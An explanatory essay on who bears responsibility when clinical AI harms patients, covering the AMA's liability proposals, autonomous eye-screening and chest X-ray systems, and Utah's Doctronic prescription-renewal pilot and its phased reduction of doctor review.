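Doctors' organisations are trying to shift some of the liability away from doctors. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the AMA's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's losses. Under such a clause, a hospital could have to pay for a vendor's mistake.

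The proposal matches the principle that each party should answer for what it could have known and changed. Its effect would depend on how legislators define "as intended". If the law protected a radiologist who accepted a false warning but not one who wrongly overruled a correct warning, radiologists would have another reason to defer to the AI, besides how jurors might judge them. Legislators could avoid this by also protecting a doctor who overrules the system and records a sound reason.

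Hospitals, meanwhile, do not want to answer for software that acts by itself. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. These groups disagree about which people or organisations should be responsible, but none of them proposes that nobody should be.

### AI that outperforms doctors

AI's accuracy is the main reason to doubt that clinicians will stay in charge. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 working alone scored 92% on written medical cases. Doctors with ordinary reference sources scored 74%, and doctors who also had GPT-4 scored 76%. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that their system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with 20% for 21 doctors. The comparison was unfair to the doctors, who could not look anything up or consult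 colleagues, but models have improved a great deal since then.

Written cases are easier for a machine than clinical work, because someone has already questioned the patient and picked out the relevant facts. Even so, the more accurate a system is, the weaker the case for having a doctor check each answer, because she can easily introduce more errors than she corrects.

Agreement with doctors is weaker evidence. Doctronic cites a study of its own AI in 500 online urgent-care visits, in which the AI and the clinician gave the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the disagreements judged the AI better in 36.1% of them, or about 35 visits. The AI and the clinician could both have been wrong in some of the cases where they agreed.

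### Eye screening and chest X-rays

Some systems already make a decision without a clinician. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. A clinic without an eye specialist takes the photographs, and the system either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year. In the trial that supported its authorisation, it detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

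The company that makes the system accepts liability for wrong results when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. Since 2019, AMA policy has been that makers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage this liability and must accept it. The clinic is still responsible for taking adequate photographs and making sure that referred patients get appointments.

A company can accept liability for its system without having to pay for every miss. The system would be expected to wrongly clear about 128 of every 1,000 people who have the disease. One of those patients might still have to prove a defect or negligence, and the company could reply that it had published the error rate. The company clearly answers for the system, but the patient may get an explanation and no money. The same can happen when a careful doctor misses something.

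In 2022, for example, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes final reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues tested a system of this kind on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. It missed so few because it used a strict threshold for classifying X-rays as normal. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it would have spared radiologists about 8% of all the images.

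No radiologist looks at an X-ray that such a system clears, so a court has no individual reading to judge. If the software is defective, EU law makes the manufacturer liable. National law determines whether the hospital is also liable for choosing the system, setting it up and failing to notice problems.

### Utah's prescription renewals

The Utah scheme extends this from reading images to authorising treatment. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals. A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle. The software checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then approves the renewal or passes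 the case to a doctor. It may not start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled drugs.

The approved list still has about 190 drugs, including blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The American College of Physicians objects that renewals can be more complex than they look, because a request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how doctors are to withdraw from individual decisions:

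| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts of the plan differ. A company founder told IT Brief UK that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

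The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and either that doctor or a second one agreed with 97%. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore approve 720, including about 22 that neither doctor would accept. It would send the other 280 to a doctor, who would consider the AI too cautious in about 87 of them. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

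After about three months, Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. The safety record is only partly reassuring because the numbers are small. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If they found none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, that limit would fall to about 0.24%.

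Phase three would make rare mistakes hard to find. Suppose the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are dangerous. A random 5% sample would contain none of the ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them all about 35% of the time.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and in April called for the pilot to be suspended. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That reason will no longer apply if the pilot reaches phase three. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, the experiment now includes pilots by three more companies, and two of the state's large health systems have signed on.

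### A name on the prescription

Under the agreement, Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its system, and must cover any losses the system causes the two state offices involved. A harmed patient can still seek any legal remedy from the company. The founder told IT Brief UK, "we will take the risk". JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* cautions that the law on malpractice by AI remains unsettled, and that the company's insurance may influence how courts view it.

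The agreement also allows a doctor to be the "named prescriber" without ever dealing with the patient. If the doctor's only role is to be named on the AI's renewals, the state's licensing division will not take action over them. This is almost the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the named prescriber appears to be in charge but does not have to justify the decision to the licensing division. The arrangement is fairer to the doctor, but a patient who sees the name could wrongly assume that a doctor has considered her case.

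### Leaving the bedside, or leaving people altogether

For narrow, routine decisions, the forecast that a clinician will always be responsible has already proved wrong in eye screening, and it will prove wrong for prescriptions if Utah's pilot program reaches phase three. The equivalent forecast for airline pilots seems more likely to hold, since regulators have not yet accepted having only one pilot at the controls during cruise. The forecast also seems fairly likely to hold for decisions like Hannah's, which depend on what the patient values, although she may need a good adviser more than someone to take responsibility for her choice.

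None of these cases takes responsibility away from people altogether, because makers and hospitals are organisations of people. To hold an AI liable, the law would have to treat it as a person that could own money and be sued. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the Commission consider such a status for advanced robots, but the Commission did not propose one. Utah, which lets an AI authorise renewals, passed a law in 2024 that bars its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

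Responsibility can still become harder to enforce when it moves to a company. A young company may run out of money, so the AMA has good reason to demand that AI companies carry adequate insurance. Decisions about thresholds and training data may also involve dozens of employees, none of whom can explain why one patient got the wrong answer, whereas a hospital board can at least ask a radiologist what she saw.

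Whoever takes on the responsibility also needs the skill to exercise it. In phase three, the doctors who check Utah's monthly sample will have to recognise bad renewals, although they may no longer make many routine ones themselves. Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation with a patient, so the doctors may come to rely on one AI to find another's mistakes. The agreement's main measure of the AI's judgement is how often it matches the doctors' judgement, and that figure would also rise if the doctors' judgement gradually shifted towards the AI's.
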